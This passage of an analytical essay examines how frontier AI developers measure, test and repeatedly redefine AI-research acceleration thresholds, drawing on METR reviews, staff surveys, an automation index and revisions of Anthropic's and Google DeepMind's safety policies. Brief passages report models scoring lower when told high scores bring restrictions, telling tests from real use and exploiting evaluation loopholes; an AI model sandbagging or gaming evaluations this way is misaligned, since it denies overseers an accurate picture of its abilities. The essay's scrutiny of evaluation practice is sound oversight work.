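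Newer models may be too capable for this proxy anyway. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was "at the upper end" of what METR could measure without new tasks. Beyond that point, the time horizon is prone to extremal failure because the result depends on a few long tasks.

### Code written and software released

Anthropic also reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80 percent figure covers only lines merged for production use. The 80 percent figure probably understates Claude's share, because the company can't trace every line to its author and because other software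 generated some of the remaining lines automatically.

A company could therefore lower this number by excluding scripts or leaving gaps in its records of who wrote what, and raise it by letting the models write long-winded code or take on work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they don't show that Anthropic's next model will arrive sooner.

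The percentage also becomes less informative as it nears 100. A nine-point rise in Claude's share of the code, from 90 to 99 percent, increases the number of AI-written lines per human-written line from nine to 99.

Anthropic's estimates of its productivity vary even more. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because research by METR suggests that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In August, it estimated the gain in overall progress at less than a factor of two. These figures measure different things and can all be right, but a trigger that required action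 once AI had "doubled productivity" would fire under the first two and not the third.

Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines of code they write, which is a reason to believe the growth in code reflects a real change in how people work. That reason would be weaker if a safety trigger depended on the count, because managers would then have an interest in the result.

The best evidence on how much of this activity reaches a finished product comes from ordinary software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and checked the method on coding tools that don't use AI. The effects below are for developers who adopted three kinds of AI tool: code autocomplete,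 agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone.

| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool | Would a 2x trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x | Yes |
| Files changed | 3.9x | Yes |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x | Yes |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x | Yes |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x | No |
| Releases | 1.3x | No |

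Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, while releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. People still have to review changes and prepare releases, and extra code adds little unless those steps speed up too. They found a similar pattern in four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps generally rose but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users needed more time to find them.

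For an AI research trigger, counts of code are likely to overstate the speed-up. Counts of releases could understate it, because the feared acceleration happens inside the company, where unreleased models can help build their successors. The company can also lower its release count by combining several releases into one or by using a new model internally for longer. Demirer and colleagues didn't study AI laboratories and caution that their numbers may not carry over to other fields, so a laboratory can't simply divide its own coding figures by the same factor.

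Bottlenecks create a further problem because they can disappear quickly. Suppose half the time in a research project goes on coding and half on reviewing and deciding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of its former time, a speed-up of 1.8x, which is too small to fire a trigger set at 2x. If AI then makes the other half ten times faster as well, the speed-up jumps to 10x. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before the company merges them. A proxy based on finished output might therefore stay below the threshold for a long time and then pass it by a wide margin between two measurements.

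### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. This comes closer to what an AI research threshold is about. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, 26 percent of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent was at AL3 or above. None of the measured work was at AL5.

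Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. A new version of Claude might grade the same work more strictly or more generously than the last, which would move the index. The index would also be too low or too high if a model underestimated or overestimated its own contribution. The raters might miss some of the most automated work if agents solved a problem without anybody discussing it in a message.

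The level assigned to a task is also easy to change. Engineers could move a task from AL4 down to AL3 by writing longer instructions, even if Claude did the same work at the same speed. Requiring a person to approve each result would keep a task out of AL5, even if that person didn't read what they approved. A company could also raise its index by giving agents many small clean-up jobs. A jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent may also exaggerate how suddenly things changed, because a modest improvement in the models can move many similar tasks up a level at once.

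The index measures who does the work, while part of Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast AI progresses. With the index at 26 percent, the company might be moving much faster than before, or human review might be preventing most of the gain. The index is still useful for comparing one half-year with the next if the company keeps the same raters and definitions.

The same publication contains a number that Anthropic would face the more familiar pressure to inflate. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that the company called this figure conservative, because it had counted as capability work the computing power that helped safety and capability equally. If Anthropic had promised to give safety 30 percent,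 it would have had a reason to count that work as safety instead.

### Staff surveys and expert estimates

When benchmarks stop being useful, a developer can survey people instead, but the way it asks can push their answers down. By February 2026 Claude had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50 percent within three months, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was small. The main question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. Four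 of them then chose the lowest option, and the fifth never directly answered the question. METR had only summaries of these conversations but saw no sign of strong pressure in them, and it agreed, based on outside evidence, that the risk was very low. Chan and colleagues add that researchers asked about AI's part in important decisions may play it down to protect their own reputations. A developer could instead ask experts to estimate the risk of catastrophe directly, which would avoid having to infer danger from ability. But it would still choose the experts and word the question, and if no catastrophe followed, nobody could tell whether 1 percent or 10 percent had been the better estimate.

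## How tests can be run late, weakly or replaced by judgement

A developer can choose a sound measure and still get a misleading result if it tests a model carelessly or too late. A low score shows only that the model failed with the help it had. Testers can nearly always give it more help, such as better prompts, a code editor, extra training on similar tasks or more computing time. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability. Testers who do too little of it may report that a model is below a threshold it has already crossed.

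### Weak tests

Extra attempts alone can change a test's result. Suppose a model solves a hacking task one time in five. A tester who lets it try once will probably see it fail. An attacker who lets it try ten times, and can tell when it has succeeded, has about an 89 percent chance of getting a solution (1 − 0.8^10).

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much test results depend on the computing budget in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). It built two simulated targets, one of them a company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. It then ran seven models with different allowances of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens required more money but no special skill. It improved results by up to 59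 percent, and the institute saw no sign of the gains levelling off. With a 59 percent gain, a model that completed ten steps on the small allowance would complete nearly 16 on the large one. If a developer had set a trigger at 12 steps, the model would have reached it only on the large allowance.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required testers to allow for this by testing versions of a model without safety training, because a refusal can look like inability, and by considering the tools, further training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. The original policy mentioned spending 1 percent of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between a model and the threshold. Anthropic removed those figures in October 2024 because, it said, specific methods go out of date and the science could not support a precise buffer. It also admitted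 that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. The explanation is reasonable, but the change made the requirement harder to audit, because an auditor could have checked the 1 percent figure against the company's computing records but can only form an opinion on whether testers tried as hard as an attacker would.

Models themselves sometimes score lower when their prompt includes a statement that high scores lead to restrictions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

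### How long a model can go without a full assessment

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to carry out a full assessment when either effective compute had risen fourfold or the company had spent six months improving its models after their initial training. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as computing power, so a model has four times as much as an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with four times the training compute. Ideally, testers would finish within about a month. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this schedule with risk reports every three to six months.

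A fixed interval covers more progress when progress is fast. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, then over six months it grows by

2^(6/4) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8

so a model that could do ten-hour tasks at one assessment would have a successor doing 28-hour tasks at the next. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also allows a report to describe the company's position up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic publishes reports six months apart, the latest one can be describing models from seven months ago by the time its replacement appears.

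| Time since the last assessment | Growth in task length | A ten-hour limit becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2x | 12 hours |
| 3 months | 1.7x | 17 hours |
| 6 months | 2.8x | 28 hours |
| 7 months | 3.4x | 34 hours |

The old policy also allowed a six-month gap between tests, so the more important loss may be its compute rule, which would have shortened the gap when progress sped up. Anthropic's current policy illustrates normal progress with a ninefold rise in effective compute per year, and doubled progress with an 81-fold rise. At the normal rate, the fourfold rise that triggered a test under the compute rule takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would come first. At the doubled rate it takes 3.8 months, so the compute rule would have required an earlier test in the situation that the AI research threshold is about.

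Anthropic kept a looser version of the idea. It promises a separate analysis whenever it releases a model it determines to be "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, but it gives no number for "significantly". In practice it has assessed its released models often, publishing system cards for new models on September 1, September 22 and November 9, 2026. Longer gaps between assessments are more likely for models that only its own staff can use.

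### Models in use before the public sees them

A company can use a model to speed up its research without releasing it, so internal models matter most for the AI research threshold. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or automated research. Staff may begin using the model some time before Anthropic makes that determination. If they used it for six weeks beforehand, the analysis could appear more than ten weeks after they started.

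Leaving out unreleased models can change the result of a measurement, as recent events at Anthropic show. METR was inside the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to data on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them under METR's codenames, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training finished between July and October. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, while Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher because it included the unreleased models. Anyone who measured only the released models would have thought Anthropic was further from doubling its earlier pace than it was.

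Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model help build the next one, but exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait gives testers some time before the model can affect its successors, but only about half the month that the old policy allowed for a full assessment.

OpenAI's rules contain another way for a model to miss a full assessment. In a 2025 footnote, OpenAI said that models derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This is sensible for a smaller, cheaper copy, which will usually be weaker than the original. It is riskier for a model that OpenAI has trained further or given better tools, and Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training. If a model has 60 percent of the ability needed to reach a threshold and each of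 four successive versions is 20 percent more capable than the last, the fourth will be at 60 × 1.2^4, or about 124 percent. The word "ordinarily" lets OpenAI make an exception, but it would usually take a test to show that one is needed.

### When every test becomes too easy

A test saturates when models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones. Anthropic's test for AI research was especially vulnerable to this because it was designed to rule the threshold out rather than to detect it. In version 2.2, the lower of two AI research thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anthropic considered this threshold ruled out if a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Failing was good evidence that a model was below the threshold, but a model that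 succeeded could be either a useful coding assistant or a replacement for the researcher.

Anthropic had largely reached that point by November 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5. It surveyed 18 employees, most of them heavy users of its coding tool. None thought the model had reached the threshold, although two described it as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the main question in the February 2026 survey of 16 employees on Claude Opus 4.6 was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

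| Model and date | Main evidence on AI research | Anthropic's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Survey of 18 employees | Threshold not reached |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Survey of 16 employees | Threshold not reached |
| Mythos 5.1, September 1, 2026 | Comparison with human researchers; pace of progress; outside tests by METR | Well below its researchers; speed-up in line with current trends |
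| Opus 5.5, September 22, 2026 | Comparison with human researchers; internal measures of pace | No sustained doubling attributable to AI |
| Mythos 5.2, November 9, 2026 | Estimated speed-up of 1.88x | Threshold not met, with stated uncertainty |

Anthropic changed the wording of the threshold between the second and third rows, so the later findings answer a somewhat different question.

The February survey would be weak evidence even if every respondent answered honestly. If 16 people chosen at random all say no, up to 17 percent of the staff could still think the answer is yes (at 95 percent confidence). The 16 were not a random sample, and a majority of staff could be wrong anyway. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no. The error favoured the result that was convenient for Anthropic, though 15 unanimous answers would be nearly as informative as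 16.

METR's larger objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could greatly accelerate research well before it replaced researchers. If METR had relied on Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. So Anthropic seems to have reached the right answer in February, but the answer was credible because of evidence from outside its report.

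When Anthropic's methods for ruling out the threshold no longer worked, it relied on a survey to go ahead with the release. The blogger Zvi responded with "Yikes" in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He agreed with the release, but thought the process was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. He also thought every other company's system was worse.

Part of Anthropic's response was to avoid relying only on such subjective assessments. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. These reports examine whether a model might undermine the company's work and how the safeguards would stop it. Under version 2.2, a model that reached the threshold would have required a similar written case about the dangers of misaligned goals, as well as ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had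 in place. By publishing a report for Opus 4.6 anyway, Anthropic did much of what declaring that the model had reached the threshold would have required, so a wrong finding mattered less.

By September, Anthropic was giving less specific reasons in its summaries. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 judged the model "well below" the company's human researchers and engineers. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 said the model was far from substituting for them and that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of pace due to AI. Anthropic described METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 and external tests of Opus 5.5 as consistent with these findings.

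Harder tests may not solve the problem for long. Anthropic told METR that Mythos 5.2 solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. The model also came close to the maximum score on a long task, of which earlier models had solved between half and three quarters. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate Anthropic's research, but said it was uncertain.

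Surveys have also become harder to interpret. In informal Slack polls in October, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace, which is consistent with its criticism in February. Anthropic has been less consistent. In February it relied on a staff survey that pointed to low ability, and in March it discounted a poll that pointed to a fourfold productivity gain. The questions were different, so both decisions may have been right, but each favoured the lower reading.

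Outside experts are not a dependable replacement, because they can underestimate the acceleration of AI R&D even when they have no commercial reason to. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.2

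When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it estimated that its progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.88 (95 percent confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28). It concluded that the model had not met the threshold of 2, "though this assessment is uncertain" (quoted from the card by Zinner). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi objects that 32 of 100 refits of the trend gave a figure of 2 or more. He argues that Anthropic therefore could not rule out a doubling and had to treat the threshold as met.

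He is right that the numbers don't rule it out, though the central estimate supports Anthropic's conclusion. Whether that was enough depends on who bears the burden of proof. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise, which would have been difficult given a roughly one-in-three chance that the model had crossed it. Under version 3.4, the AI research threshold counts as met if Anthropic determines that it is. The same estimate could therefore lead to opposite findings under the two policies, even if the tests and the number 2 stayed the same.

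The estimate could be wrong in either direction. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. It noted that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate real progress. It also noted that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look steeper. But the pace could also increase if AI takes over more research tasks. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

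Zvi goes further and calls it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep it under the threshold. His evidence is that METR had tested an early version of Model 3, on which Mythos 5.2 is based, and that this version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. This is weak evidence for a serious accusation, since developers change models before release for many reasons. Anthropic also declared the threshold met one day later, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to avoid declaring it. Still, if the company had been using the stronger version internally, a test of the released one would have understated the ability available to its researchers.

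His complaint about biology is more general. He accepts Anthropic's finding but asks what result would have changed it. Anthropic had teams design biological projects with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged that the model still fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. Without a pass mark set in advance, the company could reach the same conclusion after each modest improvement, and nobody could identify the result that should have changed it.

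In the November amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened, and might do so again. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded to METR's report in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, but that it was hard to say by how much. He also promised a report with the company's analysis of its pace and where it stands relative to the policy.

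Outsiders will have trouble settling the question themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made their work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's, without seeing much of the evidence behind either.

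### Late reports

A developer can also test a model on time and publish the results late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, first to paying subscribers and within days to free users. It did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until 22 days after the release, on April 16. That card was six pages long and gave no results under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Google published a fuller version with those results on April 28.

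Google said the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that experimental releases put a model out in a limited way to gather feedback, and that Google would publish the card when the model became generally available. She said the company had already run safety tests and adversarial red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The model did not become generally available until June, so Google published the card earlier than that standard required.

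Google decides when a model stops being experimental, but a model that anybody can use for free exposes the public to much the same risks whether or not Google calls it experimental. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was meeting them and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including some by outside testers.

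Nothing in this episode shows that Google skipped or delayed the tests. But until a developer publishes its report, outsiders cannot tell whether only the report is late, the tests were late too, or the developer would rather not discuss a result. People using Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first weeks had no way to know that it had crossed Google's early-warning level for help with hacking, though not the threshold itself, because Google only reported this later.

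Publication has since become faster. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published a model card and a separate report under its safety framework that month. Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, the release date given in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). By then Anthropic had finished training a newer model. The card included a benchmark score for an unnamed internal model, which Zvi presumes is Model 4, but Anthropic had not yet published a system card for it.

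## How AI research thresholds were redefined

When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it used a definition of the AI research threshold that was four months old and the fourth it had applied that year. A developer that redefines a threshold can change what a test result means while leaving the tests and the promised response unchanged. For example, the invented laboratory could keep its promise to move 30 percent of its researchers but delay the move for a year by redefining "doubled".

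Developers can have legitimate reasons to rewrite a threshold. Anthropic says its threshold should capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". New wording can settle a real ambiguity, make the threshold harder to reach, or remove a number that outsiders could check, and some revisions did more than one of these.

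### Anthropic's two levels

Anthropic's first policy had no threshold for AI research. The closest was a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company demoted that threshold to a checkpoint because it no longer thought such abilities required ASL-3 safeguards. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would do more testing and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would not automatically have to apply them. The company also added a threshold for AI research, which it split into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

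Anthropic showed its arithmetic for the higher level. It estimated that between 2018 and early 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and improvements made after the initial training another threefold:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two years of progress at that rate would multiply effective compute by 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The threshold would be met if anyone observed or projected that much growth in a single year.

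These figures were approximate. Rounding to a thousandfold rise put the line slightly below twice the old pace, at about 1.94 times (ln(1,000) / ln(35) ≈ 1.94). The threefold figure was an informal estimate, and using two or four instead would have moved the line to about 550-fold or 2,200-fold. But outsiders could see where each factor came from and dispute it. The calculation also covered the world's most capable model, whoever had built it, and on a literal reading it counted faster progress from any cause.

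### One threshold in place of two

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Fourteen days later, it abolished that level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a single AI research threshold, which applies once the company judges a model able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. Williams and Freund point out that this is how Anthropic had previously defined AI R&D-5, the level above the one it abolished.

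Anthropic dropped the lower level, AI R&D-4, and with it a promise to write an "affirmative case" if a model reached that level. In it, Anthropic would identify the most immediate dangers from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would cover the model's abilities, the evidence about its goals, and safeguards such as monitoring. In version 3.0 the nearest equivalent is a "strong argument" for safety, which Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but doesn't promise to produce alone. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic's risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

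Version 3.0 also keeps part of the idea in a separate threshold for AI systems with enough access and ability to plausibly carry out serious sabotage. There, too, it recommends that the industry make a strong argument that the systems won't do so. Anthropic expects to meet that standard continually but doesn't guarantee it. The difference between an affirmative case and a risk report matters most if the risk is high, because Anthropic can state a high risk in a report but could not have completed an affirmative case without arguing that the risk was acceptable.

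Although the timing looks bad, Anthropic had little to gain from avoiding a declaration on Opus 4.6, since it had already done much of what a declaration would have required. The change gave it more freedom over later models, for which an affirmative case might have been much harder to write. It also removed the level that would most naturally prompt a company to reassign researchers, since automating the work of junior researchers frees them for other work.

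Removing AI R&D-4 therefore raised the level of capability needed to trigger a response. There was a reasonable case for replacing it, because nobody had a good test for "fully automate" and Anthropic was relying on staff surveys. But Anthropic replaced a vague early threshold with a later one that was also hard to measure. It seems to have recognised the gap, because it wrote in version 3.0 that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses. That sentence was still in the policy in July 2026, but Anthropic had not added the thresholds.

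### Progress or productivity

Readers soon noticed that the new wording was ambiguous, since AI "compressing" two years into one could mean doubling the pace at which models improve or doubling how much each researcher gets done. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2, adopted the first meaning.

This clarification mattered because the two readings can give very different results. Suppose that research labour and computing power contribute equally to the pace of progress, which grows with the square root of each. If AI doubles researchers' productivity and computing power stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Productivity would have to rise fourfold for the pace to double. If labour mattered less, with an exponent of 0.3, a fourfold rise in productivity would increase the pace by a factor of only about 1.5.

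The clarification was also convenient for Anthropic. Under the reading it rejected in April, the fourfold productivity gain its research staff had reported in March would have pointed to a level well past the threshold. But the reading Anthropic chose fits the older text better, since AI R&D-5 was also about the pace of progress.

Besides addressing this ambiguity, version 3.1 added a second way to reach the threshold, which is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also required that the doubling be plausibly "substantially attributable" to automated research rather than to more staff or computing power.

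Version 3.1 also changed the baseline for measuring progress. Version 3.0 compared Anthropic's progress with the rate of progress from 2018 to 2024. Version 3.1 keeps the factor of two but applies it to the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". This corrects a flaw in the fixed baseline, under which a company could have crossed the threshold just by buying more chips. But nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI, so outsiders lost a reference point that they could estimate for themselves.

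The policy still gives an 81-fold rise in effective compute per year as an example of doubled progress. Compared with the old estimate of 35-fold a year, that would be only about 1.24 times the normal pace. Anthropic probably didn't mean to lower the threshold that far, since the example leaves out improvements made after the initial training, but the difference shows how much a threshold can move when a company changes what it counts.

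Anthropic's two descriptions of the revision differ in emphasis, and the one in the policy's changelog is more accurate. There, Anthropic called the changes "mostly clarificatory" but conceded that the new definition involved "some substantive changes". On its policy page, it called the updates minor and said they did not "significantly change the substance of the policy".

### The July revision

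Anthropic changed the definition again in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. The pace of progress now has to be double the expected rate and also double the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Even greater acceleration also has to seem likely, whereas under April's version 3.1 it was enough that the trend "could lead" to it. Staff who thought there was a 30 percent chance of further acceleration could reasonably say that the April condition was met and the July one was not.

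The five hypothetical situations in the table show the effect of the revisions. Each pace is a multiple of the average for 2018 to 2024, and the fastest extended period before AI made much difference is assumed to have had a pace of 1.3x. A model can fully replace an entry-level researcher only in the first row. Further acceleration seems likely in every row where AI has doubled the pace.

| Situation | Pace | Pace without AI | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
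|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces junior researchers | 1.4x | 1.0x | Met (lower level) | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| The company buys far more computing power | 2.2x | 2.0x | Met (upper level) | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 1.2x | 0.6x | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| AI doubles the usual pace | 2.2x | 1.0x | Met (upper level) | Met | Met | Not met |
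| AI speeds up progress further | 2.7x | 1.0x | Met (upper level) | Met | Met | Met |

Anthropic explained the July change by addressing the case in the third row. It would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The underlying slowdown might continue to cancel out AI's contribution, and then there would be no runaway acceleration.

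This is a sensible reason to exclude the third row, but that situation could still be dangerous. If the cause of the slowdown disappeared and the pace without AI returned to 1.0x, a company whose AI doubled its speed would jump from 1.2x to 2.0x. The automated researchers would also have the same opportunities for sabotage whether the overall pace was fast or slow.

But the explanation does not account for the fourth row. Anthropic could have excluded steady or slowing progress by requiring the pace to be double its historical average. It instead required double the fastest extended rate, which in this example raises the threshold from 2.0x to 2.6x. The July revision therefore clarified one case but made the threshold harder to meet in others. One argument for the higher threshold is that if the years just before a speed-up were unusually slow, a return to an ordinary fast period could be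 mistaken for an effect of AI. METR later raised that possibility about Anthropic's own data.

The new definition took effect on July 8. Anthropic's August risk report describes the company's position as of July 15, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by about then. The timing is uncomfortable, but Anthropic published the change with a marked-up copy, and in November it declared the threshold met under the stricter wording.

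A higher threshold also postpones other commitments, because Anthropic uses the same definition to decide which models count as "highly capable". The company promises that if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise takes effect later under version 3.4 than it would have under version 3.1.

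On July 24, sixteen days after version 3.4 took effect, Anthropic revised the automated-research threshold in its Frontier Compliance Framework to match the July wording. The framework is a separate document that Anthropic wrote to meet its legal obligations. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI developers revised their safety frameworks, reproduces the changelog that records the change. Readers can't compare the old and new wording because Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the document.

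### Deciding how much of a speed-up is due to AI

Even if everybody agrees on how fast progress is, they may disagree about how much of it to credit to AI. Suppose that a developer's progress runs at 2.4 times its former pace and that its staff credit 1.3x of this to extra computing power. They divide one by the other:

2.4 / 1.3 ≈ 1.85

The part attributable to AI is below 2x, so the developer reports that the threshold has not been met. It would reach the same finding with any figure above 1.2x for computing power. Other defensible methods lead to the conclusion that the threshold has been met.

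| Treatment of the extra computing power | Result | Threshold of 2x |
|---|---|---|
| Divide it out | 2.4 / 1.3 = 1.85x | Not met |
| Subtract it from the total | 2.4 − 0.3 = 2.1x | Met |
| Credit AI with half of it, because AI-written software freed up the machines | 2.4 / √1.3 = 2.1x | Met |
| Ask whether progress has doubled and AI caused most of the rise | 2.4x, about 70% of it due to AI on a log scale | Met |

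Division is the natural method if the effects multiply, but Anthropic's policy doesn't clearly require it. The policy compares progress with the rate expected without AI. If that expected rate already includes the extra computing power, the first row is correct. But then the condition that the doubling be "substantially attributable" to automation adds almost nothing, because any speed-up beyond the expected rate would be due to AI. The condition makes more sense if the expected rate is a simple projection of past progress, in which case the last row applies.

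Anthropic only has to find the attribution "plausible", which favours a declaration. A company could rely on that word to justify declaring, or on division to avoid it. Publishing even an imperfect method in advance would remove most of this freedom.

The word "sustained" is also open to interpretation. Anthropic said in September that Opus 5.5 had not brought a sustained doubling of pace due to AI, but the definition in its policy doesn't say how many months a doubling must last. It describes doubling as two years of progress in one, and allows the company to act on what it expects as well as on what it has observed. If the monthly pace over six months were 2.4x, 2.3x, 1.6x, 2.5x, 2.2x and 1.7x, the average for every three-month period would be above 2, but the pace would never stay above 2 for three months in a row. A company could call the doubling sustained if it used the three-month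 average, but not if it required three consecutive months above 2. If it waited for a full year of data, it would confirm the doubling only after the two years' worth of progress had happened.

### Google DeepMind's missing number

Google DeepMind changed fewer words, but the change may have had a larger effect. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, set an AI research threshold for a model that "can or has been used to accelerate AI development", resulting in substantially faster progress ("e.g. 2x") than in 2020–2024. Version 3.0, from that September, requires that the model "has been used" this way and compares the acceleration with "historical rates" instead. Zhu quotes both versions and considers the change a weakening.

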